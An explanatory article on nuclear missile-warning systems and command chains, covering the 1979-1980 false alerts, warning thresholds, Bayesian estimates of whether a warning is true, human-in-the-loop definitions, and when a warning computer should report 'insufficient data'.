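# Automated decisions on incomplete data in nuclear and military command, and the case for a human in the loop

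## How missile warning reaches a person who can decide

Nuclear-armed states watch for missile attack with satellites, radars and computers, and the people who command their forces would have only minutes to act on a warning. The data are never complete. A satellite detects heat, which may come from a rocket motor or from something harmless. A radar detects a moving object, and a computer has to calculate where it will land. The system can give a false warning of an attack or miss a real one. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, computers, links, command posts and procedures that carry warnings up to a leader and orders back down to the forces. People have argued since the Cold War about how much a machine should judge from partial data, and where in the chain a person has to decide.

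In a magazine article, *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist who later became US secretary of defense, distinguished strategic from tactical warning. Strategic warning comes largely from intelligence work and indicates that an attack is imminent, while tactical warning comes from sensors and indicates that an attack has already begun. Carter thought tactical warning could do little for the population because there is not enough time. It lets bombers and airborne command posts leave their bases before the first warheads arrive, and it makes a threat of prompt retaliation believable. He thought its most important use might be to give the president a record of the kind and size of the attack, which would be hard to collect afterwards.

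### From the satellite to the command post

In June 1980 a fault at the main US warning centre produced false indications of a Soviet attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described the whole warning chain as it stood that year.

A missile warning started with infrared satellites, which detected the heat of a burning missile motor shortly after launch. Computers compared that heat signature with those on file for Soviet missiles. Ground-based radars then tracked the missile itself. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, in Greenland, England and Alaska, had the first radars that would have detected intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) fired from the Soviet Union. Pave Paws radars in Massachusetts and California covered missiles from submarines off either coast, two older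 radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico, and a radar in North Dakota could detect ICBMs near the end of their flight.

Engineers call this pairing dual phenomenology, meaning that two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics should confirm the same attack. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may produce an infrared signal like a rocket motor's, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Hart and Goldwater called the arrangement a fundamental feature of the system and an important cross-check on ambiguous data.

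*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, describes how a warning travels from the sensor to the command post. The satellite relays its signal to a ground station, where a computer analyses it and passes the result to an operator. The computer then generates a message to the command posts, where staff check that it really came from the station. Meanwhile, the sensors keep tracking the object and send updates. An operator watches each stage and can declare the reading false, either because it resembles a natural event or because he has little confidence in the computer's report.

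Four command posts received the results in 1980:

- the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado;
- the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles;
- the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon;
- an alternate to the Pentagon centre, underground at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

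Satellites and Pave Paws radars sent their data directly to all four posts, and NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three. In a submarine attack, each duty officer could therefore compare two separately computed displays. All other sensors sent their data only to NORAD, and the other posts saw only NORAD's results, so the radar half of the cross-check for an ICBM attack depended on a single centre, NORAD, and its outgoing lines.

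### The three conferences

At any sign of a threat, or when data was ambiguous, the four posts began a formal series of telephone conferences, each of which brought in more senior people.

The first was the missile display conference, held among the duty officers. Any of the four posts could call it, according to Marsh. During the conference, NORAD's specialists checked for harmless explanations. One centre telephoned the sensor sites to confirm the reading, another compared the object with the more than 4,000 already known to be in space, a third looked at solar activity, and a fourth supplied intelligence, such as notice of a scheduled Soviet test. NORAD's commander ended the conference once he had judged whether the data showed a threat to North America.

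If the commander saw a possible threat, the next step was a threat assessment conference. This added senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer. Its job was to determine the nature of the threat and order first steps to protect the forces. In Marsh's account, the commander also reported high confidence in his judgement at this stage if more than one type of sensor had confirmed the launch, and low confidence otherwise.

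The last was the missile attack conference, which brought in all the senior personnel, including the president. Nobody had convened one by the time the senators reported, and Marsh wrote five years later that this was still true.

Few warnings passed from one level to the next, and the people in this chain spent nearly all their time dismissing them. By the senators' count, the posts held 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 to the end of June 1980, many of them prompted by a physical event that a sensor had picked up or by a change in the sensors themselves. They held another 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats, about two a week, and four threat assessment conferences. One of those four concerned real missiles, which a Soviet submarine force had fired in training, and the other three were false alarms.

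Without waiting for the president, SAC's commander could send bomber crews to their aircraft and order the aircraft into the air to save them from destruction on the ground. Unlike bombers, land-based missiles cannot be called back, and the order to fire one had to come from the highest level of command. Carter wrote in 1985 that formal authority belonged to the president and the secretary of defense together, under the name National Command Authorities. In present-day descriptions, the president alone has the power to order nuclear use. One command judged whether an attack was happening, and a separate command would respond to it. Hart and Goldwater found nobody in the Defense Department who disagreed with that separation, though they noted that almost nobody had studied it formally.

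### How many minutes are left

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast takes much less time. Carter gave 10 minutes, and Marsh gave 9 to 12 for a typical shot and 4 to 15 at the extremes. Marsh then subtracted the time each step in the chain would take. Her figures come from a model. The table gives minutes after launch, except in the last row.

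| Step in Marsh's model | ICBM, 30-minute flight | Submarine missile, 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the launch | 2 | 2 |
| The computer labels it a threat or no threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A radar detects the same missile | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD's commander states high or low confidence | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Last moment to order a retaliatory launch | 24 to 27 | 6 to 9 |
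| Minutes left for the president | 14 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

The president has to give any order early enough before impact for crews to receive the message, decode it, check that it is genuine and unlock the missiles. Marsh allowed three minutes for this if everything went as in training, and six with time added for shock and confusion. Even if each conference took only a minute and ran while the staff were waiting for radar data, the conferences slightly reduced the president's best case, to 20.5 minutes for an ICBM and 2.5 for a submarine-launched missile.

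The second detection comes three to seven minutes after the computer has labelled the launch, depending on the missile's path. A low trajectory keeps the missile out of the radar's view for longer. The president has time to wait for the second detection in an ICBM attack, but in a submarine attack the wait may use up all the available time. In Marsh's model, a launch from 500 miles offshore left no time for a decision. Waiting for a second detection is the best guard against a false warning, but it is hardest to do when the missiles arrive fastest. Hart and Goldwater added that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts in the first minutes, after which the country would depend on whatever had taken off in time.

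### Launch on warning and launch under attack

These minutes matter most for the land-based missiles, which an attacker might destroy in their silos. Launch on warning means firing them in retaliation on sensor evidence, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Some authors distinguish it from launch under attack. In Marsh's usage, a country launches on warning if it fires after one kind of sensor has reported an attack and the sensor site has confirmed the reading, with low confidence. It launches under attack if it waits until two kinds of sensor agree and the predicted impact point lies in friendly territory, which gives high confidence. She wrote that in 1985 the United States had a launch-under-attack policy but not a launch-on-warning policy.

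Other writers of the time used the words differently, as Marsh complained. Steinbruner treated the two terms as one. Sennott and her co-authors took launch on warning to mean firing whenever a situation could not be ruled harmless. Bracken took it to mean authorizing officers in advance to fire if signs of attack appeared, which does not strictly require a radar or computer. It is hard to assess a claim that a country does or does not "launch on warning" without knowing whose definition is being used.

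Marsh also estimated how much the second sensor reduces the risk of a false alarm starting a war. From NORAD's records, she counted six false alarms in six years, a rate λ of one a year. If a single false alarm were enough to start a war, the expected wait would be at least a year, and longer if the staff resolved some alarms in time, as they had resolved all six. For a double false alarm, she assumed that alarms arrive at random and independently, so the chance of a second one within *k* minutes of the first is 1 − e^(−λ*k*), or roughly λ*k*. Subtracting three minutes to fire from an ICBM's 30-minute flight leaves 27 minutes in which the two alarms could overlap. With 525,600 minutes in a year, λ*k* is 27/525,600, or about 0.00005, so the expected wait is more than 19,000 years.

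That number deserves little weight because it assumes the two sensors fail independently and leaves out faults in the equipment that handles data from both. Such faults caused the alarms of November 1979, when someone let simulated data into NORAD's computer, and June 1980, when a chip failed in the device that prepared NORAD's messages. A second kind of sensor helps with such a fault only if somebody checks the data directly from the sensors.

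### What is public about the system today

Much of the present US system is secret. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes it from open sources and acknowledges that parts of the description are inferred. (The paper uses "strategic warning" for the detection of an attack in progress, which Carter calls "tactical warning".) The system's basic structure is still similar to that of 1980. Infrared satellites and ground radars, now supplemented by radar aircraft, send data to command centres, and most of the infrastructure dates from the Cold War. By some estimates, NC3 as a whole has more than 200 systems.

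Computers do more of the early work. If the processed data pass a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic path, the system automatically generates and classifies an alert. Other software calculates trajectories, impact points and time to target, compares them with intelligence databases to help judge whether the alert is genuine, and presents response options to commanders. Once a person has decided to launch, software can also compose the authenticated launch message. According to Saltini and colleagues, none of these programs decides to launch, and human analysts verify the output.

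In 1980 a single ambiguous satellite reading was enough to bring the duty officers together, but Saltini and colleagues write that an alert now requires at least two independent sensor systems. The rule may have become stricter, or "alert" may now refer to a later stage in the process, but it is hard to tell from outside.

Far less is publicly known about the Soviet system and its Russian successor. Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian system as large and decades old, like the American one, with hundreds of ground, space and airborne nodes under a single decision-maker. Marsh, an American officer relying on public Soviet statements, believed that Soviet planners favoured striking first and had made quick or automatic launch a leading design goal for their ICBMs. She quoted the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who in 1983 threatened "automatic massive retaliation" if new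 American missiles went to Western Europe. But she found it unimaginable that the Soviet Union would keep its forces in a launch-on-warning mode in peacetime.

### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a person's place in such a system come from the debate over autonomous weapons. A human is in the loop if the system cannot act until a person authorises the action. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself but a person can stop it. If nobody can authorise or stop the action, the human is out of the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the current scholarly definitions to a Human Rights Watch report of November 2012, which described in-the-loop weapons as robots that "can select targets and deliver force only with a human command".

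The US Defense Department published its first policy on the subject two days after that report, as the organisation noted in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The policy was Directive 3000.09, and Carter, by then deputy secretary of defense, signed it. The word "loop" appears nowhere in it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) instead has these categories:

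- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only targets "that have been selected by a human operator". This corresponds to a human in the loop.
- An autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" once someone has activated it.
- A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one that gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. This corresponds to a human on the loop.

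An autonomous system without that means of intervention leaves the human out of the loop. Secondary sources are sometimes imprecise about the directive's wording. For example, the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* attributes to the department a 2012 definition that requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets", but that phrase does not occur in the directive.

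The department replaced the directive in January 2023 and kept the definition of an autonomous weapon almost unchanged. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote it, would prefer to drop terms like "human in the loop" for such weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he argues that these terms suggest continuous supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have, and says that the department left "human in the loop" out on purpose. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which a commander can exercise before anyone fires the weapon. Horowitz makes an exception for nuclear weapons, where US policy promises a human in the loop and where he thinks the phrase arguably makes sense.

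The American warning chain of 1980 had humans in the loop by any of these definitions, since only trained personnel could order action in response to a warning. But the definitions were written for weapons and concern the final authorisation. They do not limit how much computers can sort, filter and label the data before the person who authorises action sees any of it.

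## How a warning computer turns uncertain signals into an alarm

The designers of a warning computer have to choose a warning threshold, the amount of evidence at which the system issues a warning. With a low threshold, the system catches nearly every real attack but also issues many false warnings. Raising the threshold makes false warnings rare, but the system may then miss a small or poorly observed attack. No setting avoids both errors, because some harmless events produce stronger signals than some real launches.

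According to Hart and Goldwater, it was a continuing problem to make the satellites of 1980 sensitive enough to detect every launch without flooding the staff with irrelevant detections. Marsh went further and wrote that the military cannot make one error less likely without making the other more likely. That is true of one sensor and a fixed amount of data. A better sensor, or a second kind of sensor, can reduce both errors, but it costs money and often takes time.

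Robert Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, analysed the trade-off for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon. All his numbers are hypothetical, and he deliberately avoided describing how real systems gather or interpret their data. His model has an automatic detector and an automatic decision rule but no people, because he thought designers could always add them later to supervise the machine and handle unforeseen events. He admitted that leaving people out went somewhat against the accepted philosophy.

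### Eleven detections in five minutes

Turner defined an attack as 20 or more missiles launched at the United States within five minutes. He wanted a 95% chance of a warning at least 20 minutes before the first impact. He thought this would deter an attacker about as well as certain detection, and he left open whether 80% might be enough.

The computer in his model keeps a running count of the launches detected in the past five minutes and issues a warning when the count reaches the threshold. Suppose the sensors have a 0.70 chance of detecting each missile, independently of the others, and never count a missile twice. A 20-missile attack then produces 14 detections on average. The chance of at least 11 is the sum of the binomial probabilities from 11 to 20:

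P(warning) = Σ C(20, *n*) × 0.7^*n* × 0.3^(20−*n*), for *n* = 11 to 20, which is about 0.95.

A threshold of 11 therefore meets the requirement.

False detections also add to the count. Turner first assumed that they arrive at random and independently, at a steady rate of *r* an hour. A false warning occurs when a false detection arrives and exactly *N* − 1 others are already in the window, where *N* is the threshold and *T* the length of the window in hours:

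false warnings per hour = *r* × (*rT*)^(*N*−1) × e^(−*rT*) / (*N*−1)!

At 20 false detections an hour, the five-minute window contains fewer than two on average. The chance that it already contains ten others when a new one arrives is about 1 in 116,000. But 20 an hour is 175,200 a year, so the system issues about 1.5 false warnings a year. Turner's results for other rates, with the same window and threshold, show how steeply the number of false warnings rises with the rate of false detections.

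| False detections per hour | False warnings per year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0017, or one in about 600 years |
| 20 | 1.5 |
| 50 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 94,000 |

An increase of about 4% in false detections can also raise the number of false warnings by half. At 20.6 false detections an hour the system issues two false warnings a year, and at 21.5 it issues three. Designers can promise a particular false-warning rate only if they know very precisely how often natural events will cause false detections, and that this frequency will stay the same.

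How many false warnings people can tolerate depends on what they do when they receive one. Turner assumed that two a year would be acceptable, but only because the warnings in his example just alerted the forces. Other systems would have to confirm an attack before anyone took a more serious step. He expected a real system to use several thresholds, perhaps including one of 100 launches for a message that would prompt a more serious response.

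Raising the threshold also allows larger attacks to go without a warning, a risk that the false-warning rate does not measure. If engineers improved the sensors until they detected 99% of missiles, they could raise the threshold to 19 and still catch more than 95% of 20-missile attacks. False warnings would almost disappear, but an attacker could then launch 18 missiles without setting off a warning, compared with 10 under the old threshold. Turner therefore recommended the lowest threshold that keeps false warnings tolerable. An attacker could also stay below the threshold by spreading the launches over a period longer than the five-minute window.

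### One event counted as two or three

The formula treats every false detection as a separate event. When sensors overlap, a single natural event may set off two or three of them, and the computer will count it more than once unless it identifies the signals as having the same cause.

Turner tested how grouping affects the estimate by holding the total at 20.6 false detections an hour and changing only how they were grouped. If they all arrive separately, that rate gives two false warnings a year. One unmatched pair every two hours roughly doubled the number of false warnings, and Turner estimated that a computer that matched 97.5% of paired signals correctly would still let through about that many pairs. With six pairs and 0.6 triplets an hour, the system issued about 180 false warnings a year, or one every two days. If all the detections came in pairs, there were 149 a year, and if they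 all came in threes, there were more than 1,000.

The total noise is the same in every case. Eleven separate coincidences within five minutes are very rare, but six pairs, or four groups of three, are enough to reach the threshold.

Imperfect matching can also make harmless launches trigger a warning. Turner required that a group of five or fewer satellites or test missiles have at most a 10% chance of causing a warning. With perfect matching, five launches can never reach the count of 11 needed for a warning. He then let each launch produce zero to four detections. The chance of a warning was 6% when most launches produced none or one, 44% when all five outcomes were equally likely, and 69% when four detections was the most common outcome.

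Extra sensors make the system more likely to detect a real missile, but they also give the computer more signals to match. Turner concluded that false warnings could offset much of the benefit. The extra data help only if the computer can identify which signals come from the same event.

### What confirmation adds, and what it assumes

Turner next combined three separate warning systems, each with a 95% chance of catching an attack and two false warnings a year. If a warning from any one of them is enough to raise the alarm, the combination catches 99.99% of attacks and issues six false warnings a year. If a second system has to confirm within ten minutes, the combination catches 99.3% of attacks, and false warnings fall to one in about 4,200 years. If all three must report an attack, it catches only 86% of attacks, fewer than a single system catches.

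Lowering the threshold for confirmation recovers most of that loss. Turner argued that a system can work with weaker evidence if it only has to confirm an existing warning, so he tried a confirming threshold of 8 detections instead of 11. The rule that all three must agree then catches 99.6% of attacks, with one false warning in about 24,000 years. Under the two-of-three rule, the same change raises the false-warning rate to one in 31 years.

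In these calculations, each system contributes only a yes or a no. Turner thought that comparing details such as launch times and flight paths would suppress false warnings much more effectively. But that comparison needs its own threshold for how closely the details must match. A stricter threshold confirms fewer false events but leaves more real ones partly verified or unverified.

Confirmation appears to give both high detection and few false warnings, but it takes time because the combined system has to wait for the slowest confirmation it requires. In Turner's example, warnings from three systems each arrive at a random moment within the same five minutes, and waiting for all three takes about 2.4 minutes longer on average than acting on the first. If one system warns 20 minutes before impact and the one that must confirm it warns 10 minutes before, speeding up the first does not make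 the alarm any earlier.

The very low false-warning rates also depend on the three systems being independent. Turner assumed that they are, although he acknowledged that in practice, false detections by different systems might not be independent. Marsh's estimate of one double false alarm in more than 19,000 years rests on the same assumption.

### How likely it is that a warning is true

An officer looking at a warning needs to know how likely it is to be true. The false-warning rate and the detection rate are not enough to work this out, because it also depends on the prior probability, which is how likely an attack was judged to be before the sensor data arrived. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining the prior with the new evidence.

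All the inputs here are assumptions. The system issues two false warnings a year and detects 95% of attacks, as in Turner's specification. In calm times, people expect one attack in 1,000 years. During a crisis, the rate rises to one attack in 10 years. This is a fairly cautious figure, because it means a chance of less than 1% over 30 days. US forces spent that long at a raised level of alert during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, according to the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013).

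In 1,000 calm years, the system issues 2,000 false warnings and, on average, 0.95 true ones. The chance that a warning is true is therefore 0.95 / 2,000.95, or about 0.05%. In ten years at the crisis rate, it issues 20 false warnings and 0.95 true ones, so the chance rises to 0.95 / 20.95, or about 4.5%.

A second sensor of a different kind might confirm 95% of real attacks but only 0.1% of false warnings. Over the 1,000 calm years, it would confirm two false warnings and about 0.9 true ones, so a confirmed warning would be true about 31% of the time. At the crisis rate, it would be true about 98% of the time.

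Finally, suppose the two sensors share a fault, perhaps in a computer that handles data from both, and the second sensor confirms 10% of false warnings. In calm times it now confirms 200 false warnings, and the chance that a confirmed warning is true falls to about 0.45%. In the crisis, that chance is about 31%.

| How often people expect an attack | One sensor warns | An independent second sensor confirms | A second sensor with a shared fault confirms |
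|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.05% | 31% | 0.45% |
| Once in 10 years | 4.5% | 98% | 31% |

One expression covers all six results. If *a* is the expected number of attacks a year, *d* the chance of detection, *c* the share of real attacks that the second sensor confirms, *f* the number of false warnings a year and *q* the share of those that the second sensor confirms, then

odds that a confirmed warning is true = (*a* × *d* × *c*) / (*f* × *q*).

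For a single sensor, *c* and *q* are both 1. 31% appears twice because a crisis multiplies *a* by 100 and the shared fault multiplies *q* by 100, and these two increases cancel exactly. A fault that nobody knows about can therefore offset as much evidence as a change from calm to crisis provides.

The right response to a warning depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on these percentages. A 4.5% chance of attack may be ample reason to send bomber crews to their aircraft, since the crews can switch off the engines and go back to barracks. But a 98% chance is a poor basis for firing missiles that nobody can recall, because about one confirmed warning in 46 would still be false.

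The calculation needs a value for *a*, which the sensors never supply. The same readings from the same instruments give 31% in calm times and 98% in a crisis, entirely because the judgement about the adversary differs. A designer can write a value for that judgement into the software in advance, or a person can supply it on the day.

### The record for 1979 and 1980

American conference records show how many warnings of each kind the system produced. According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 78 more to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Over the whole period, they called four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conferences.

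The value of *f* therefore depends on which stage counts as a warning. Counting every conference on a possible threat gives 78 for 1979, while counting only threat assessment conferences gives two, which happens to match Turner's hypothetical figure. Marsh used the smaller count and pointed out that Sennott and Crissey, two other modellers of accidental war, had used the larger. At 78 false warnings a year, the 4.5% in the crisis example would fall to about 0.12%.

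*f* is not constant either. According to NORAD figures that Marsh obtained from the Air Force, the number of conferences on possible threats rose every year, from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. She attributed the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules about when to call a conference. If tests and exercises also increase during a crisis, false warnings may rise along with the danger of attack, and the example above would overstate how strongly a warning in a crisis indicates an attack.

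Only two of the four threat assessment conferences began with a sensor detection. On 3 October 1979, the radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected a rocket body about to fall out of low orbit and generated a false report of launch and impact. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four training missiles from near the Kuril Islands, and one of them had an unusual predicted impact area. Marsh included this conference among her six false alarms, although the missiles were real. The other two alarms came from simulated data in November 1979 and a failed chip in June 1980, both in equipment that carried data from many sensors. Three false alarms are far too few to estimate a rate, but they are a good reason to take the last column of the table seriously.

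The June fault shows how such an error gets past a second sensor. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would appear. The broken chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with the digit 2, in the fields for both submarine and land-based missiles. Because this happened after the computer had finished analysing the sensor data, better satellites or an extra radar would not have prevented the false message. NORAD had no display of what it was sending out. The command posts could recognise the message as false because the direct feeds from the sensors showed nothing and the displays at different posts disagreed.

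NORAD spokesmen told the senators that computers or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, though nobody kept records of this before June 1980. Without such records, an analyst cannot calculate how often a shared fault would produce false confirmation.

The conference counts also provide very little evidence of how often the system would miss an attack, because no attack occurred. Turner had explained in 1969 why this problem would persist. Analysts can build confidence in strategic warning by checking it against lesser crises. They can try out tactical warning only in limited tests, including other countries' missile tests, and have to infer from those how it would perform in an attack. The March 1980 conference confirms that the sensors could detect a few missiles, but it does not show how they would perform against hundreds, or against an enemy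 who was jamming them.

The record does not establish the prior probability of an attack either. Even at the crisis rate of one attack in 10 years, the chance of eighteen months without an attack is 86%, so the absence of an attack in 1979 and 1980 is compatible with both rows of the table.

### Where the prior comes from

In practice, US officers have let the political situation influence how they read the sensors. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command and wrote that NORAD in effect gave strategic intelligence the same weight as infrared satellites and ground radars. A positive indication from any two of the three was enough for a high-confidence assessment, so a single false alarm during high tension could convince NORAD that an attack was under way. Barrett and colleagues compare the intelligence estimate to a Bayesian prior.

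The crisis should count, but the example does not support giving all three sources equal weight. The chance of attack is 4.5% when one sensor gives a warning during a crisis, and 31% when two independent sensors do so in calm times. A warning from one sensor would be as likely true as false only if people already expected attacks at a rate of about two a year, or a roughly 16% chance within a 30-day crisis. A leader might expect that in a very bad month, but a rule that always gives high tension the same weight as a radar track assumes it in every crisis.

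According to Blair, NORAD worried that an unexplained sensor outage might be sabotage, and in a nuclear crisis it would treat the loss of a sensor as a positive indication of attack. The command post may be unable to tell a broken sensor from a hostile act, so in a crisis an ordinary equipment failure could have supplied the second of the two indications needed for high confidence.

Russian practice appears to have been similar in part. Barrett and colleagues cite a study edited by Pavel Podvig, which says that the satellite signal may matter less once the forces are on high alert, and that the system can send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone. The radars may then apply somewhat stricter criteria and track the objects for longer. Requiring more evidence from the radars partly makes up for the missing satellite confirmation, but leaves less time to respond.

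All these rules assume that officers know the prior, at least roughly. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995) considered the possibility that they may not. In their model, sensors can miss a real attack or signal one that isn't happening. Probability is a degree of belief in each event (attack or no attack, signal or no signal, action or no action), and new signals change the degree of belief in an attack. These probabilities may be "fuzzy" because the evidence behind them may be scarce. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck wanted to represent that second layer of uncertainty while keeping to the rules of probability. They also asked how much it should affect a decision when the possible mistake is an accidental nuclear attack.

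The earlier example shows why this layer matters. Suppose an officer is 90% sure that the calm rate of one attack in 1,000 years applies, but gives a 10% chance to the crisis rate of one in 10. On average, he expects about one attack in 92 years. When one sensor warns, he should put the chance of a real attack at 0.5%. When an independent second sensor confirms the warning, he should raise it to 83%. Had he been certain of the calm rate, he would have said 31%. The sensors' agreement is also evidence that the crisis rate is the true one. His final answer depends mostly on his initial 10% doubt, for which he may have had hardly any evidence.

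An officer who receives only the figure of 83% cannot tell whether it came from good sensors and weak evidence about the adversary, or from mediocre sensors and good evidence about the adversary. In the first case, he would learn more by finding out what the adversary is doing, and in the second by checking the equipment.

In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) also considered four policies for responding to a missile attack, including launch on impact and launch under attack. They made the choice depend partly on how reliable the warning system's information is. On that view, a country that cannot rule out shared faults has less reason to adopt a policy that relies on early sensor reports.

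*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later paper by Blum and Paté-Cornell, models an intelligence analyst who has seen some signs of an attack in preparation and can either alert the leader at once or wait until she knows more. She updates her prior probabilities for several possible scenarios, using signals that may be independent or correlated. Her choice also depends on how quickly the crisis is developing, since another signal may resolve the doubt or may arrive too late to help. Turner's computer did not have the option of waiting, because its count was either below the threshold or had reached it.

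## When a machine should answer "insufficient data"

Turner's computer gave no warning at ten detections and a warning at eleven, although the evidence was almost the same. A machine can also abstain by reporting that the data do not support a decision, then passing the case to a person or waiting for further observation, such as another minute of radar tracking.

### Abstention and the messages that resemble it

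A command post has to distinguish an abstention from silence, from a weak alarm and from a fault.

| Message | What it means | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| No attack detected | The sensors were working, could see the area and picked up nothing like an attack | Keep watching |
| Low-confidence alarm | An attack is the likeliest reading of thin evidence | Take cheap precautions and seek confirmation |
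| Equipment failure | A sensor, computer or link is down, so its silence carries no information | Use another source |
| Abstention | The equipment works and has detected something, but the data fit both an attack and a harmless cause | Collect what is missing, or pass the case to a person |

The absence of a warning is evidence against an attack only if the sensors could have detected one. Turner suggested that a warning system might include a second set of sensors to check whether the main ones were working and what they covered.

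US Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), which directs US nuclear forces, has its staff report the state of the sensors separately from what the sensors detect. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) describes the command's rules as they stood in 2011, based on a redacted copy that Hayes's research organisation, the Nautilus Institute, obtained under freedom-of-information law. Staff rated a system's coverage of a threat area green at 75% or more, yellow from 25% to just under 75%, and red below 25%.

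The less area sensors cover, the less their silence rules out an attack. Suppose the estimated chance of an attack is 10%, the sensors miss nothing in the area they cover, and an attack is equally likely to come from anywhere. Silence from a system with 75% coverage, which counts as green, lowers the chance to 2.7%. With 20% coverage, silence lowers it only to 8.2%. An attacker who knew where the gap was would use it, so the chances after silence would be higher than these figures.

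### What two sensors can establish together

Turner considered what a central computer could conclude from two similar systems that watch the same region and report at nearly the same time. The computer compares when each event happened and how the object moved. He listed five possible results:

- Verified: one report from each system matches closely enough for the computer to merge them.
- Partially verified: two reports agree in some respects, but the discrepancies are too large to merge them with confidence.
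- Unresolved: several reports match one another, so the events are confirmed, but the computer cannot tell which report belongs with which.
- Unverified: one system reports an event that the other should have seen, and the other has no matching report.
- Unverifiable: the event happened outside the region that both systems watch.

Only a verified event supports a plain yes, and the computer must still work out whether the missile is heading for the United States. No result supports a plain no. An unverified event comes closest, but it could be either a false detection by one system or a real missile that the other system missed or described badly.

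In an unresolved event, the data may be enough to confirm that missiles are in the air but not to reconstruct the path of any one of them. "Insufficient data" is therefore always an answer to a particular question. The same reports may be enough to send bomber crews to their aircraft but not to tell the president where the missiles will land. Turner also thought that some attacks might be detectable but leave no reliable evidence of who had launched them, and that this might rule out retaliation altogether.

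The results also require different next steps. More tracking may clear up the discrepancies in a partially verified event. Waiting for the second system won't help with an unverifiable event, because that system cannot see the region, so the staff need another source. If a computer reported all these cases as "insufficient data", the staff would not know what was missing.

Turner described a "check-back" rule under which the computer looks for the missing evidence itself. When one system issues a warning, the computer searches what another system observed earlier. That system may have detected too little to issue its own warning but enough to support this one.

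Satellites and radars are harder to compare than Turner's two similar systems. The radar's report comes minutes after the satellite's, so the computer must predict from the satellite's data what the radar should observe. The prediction adds error, and Turner noted that the computer must accept a looser match to allow for it. When systems are too different for even that comparison, the computer can only check whether one hypothetical event would account for both reports. To do this, it needs a list of hypotheses detailed enough to include the true one and short enough to search in time.

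### How commanders express doubt

People in the warning chain have long said how confident they are in their reports. In the 1980s, the operator of a Pave Paws radar passed on the predicted time and place of impact along with his or her confidence in the report, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985). NORAD's commander then told the other command posts whether his own confidence was high or low.

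A low-confidence assessment is still an alarm, but it worked like an abstention. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, nobody took significant action until a second source had verified the satellite reports, unless a single source provided early and substantial evidence.

The grades in Marsh's account reflect how many kinds of sensor agree, which is a poor guide to how likely an attack is. In the earlier example of two sensors, the chance that a confirmed warning was true ranged from 0.45% to 98%, depending on the political situation and on whether the sensors shared a fault. All of those warnings would have been graded "high confidence". A commander could adjust for the political situation from his own knowledge, but not for a shared fault he didn't know about.

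More recent descriptions include a middle grade of confidence. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, write that a warning with "medium or high confidence" brings the president and advisers into an emergency conference. Unlike everyone below, the president cannot pass an uncertain case upward. Falcone and colleagues point out that even not retaliating is then a deliberate choice, made without knowing whether the warning is true.

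The 2011 instruction requires strategic warning to be "unambiguous", a word it uses throughout, but also acknowledges that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". Hayes thinks it is often misleading, "if not delusional", to base procedures on unambiguous information, since real information is normally degraded. His criticism is fair if officers read "unambiguous" as a description of their data. They could also read it as a condition for releasing a report, which would amount to an order to withhold reports until the data are clear. They would then need a way to tell the command posts that they have a signal they cannot interpret.

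### The literal phrase

There appears to be no public record of an operational warning or command computer answering with the words "insufficient data", but much of the software is secret, so one may have done so.

The phrase "insufficient data" is best known from fiction. In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Last Question" (1956), two technicians ask a giant computer called Multivac whether anyone can reverse the running down of the universe. It replies "INSUFFICIENT DATA FOR MEANINGFUL ANSWER", and its successors give much the same reply until the stars have gone out. Unlike Asimov's computer, which can keep collecting data for as long as the universe lasts, a missile-warning computer has only a few minutes.

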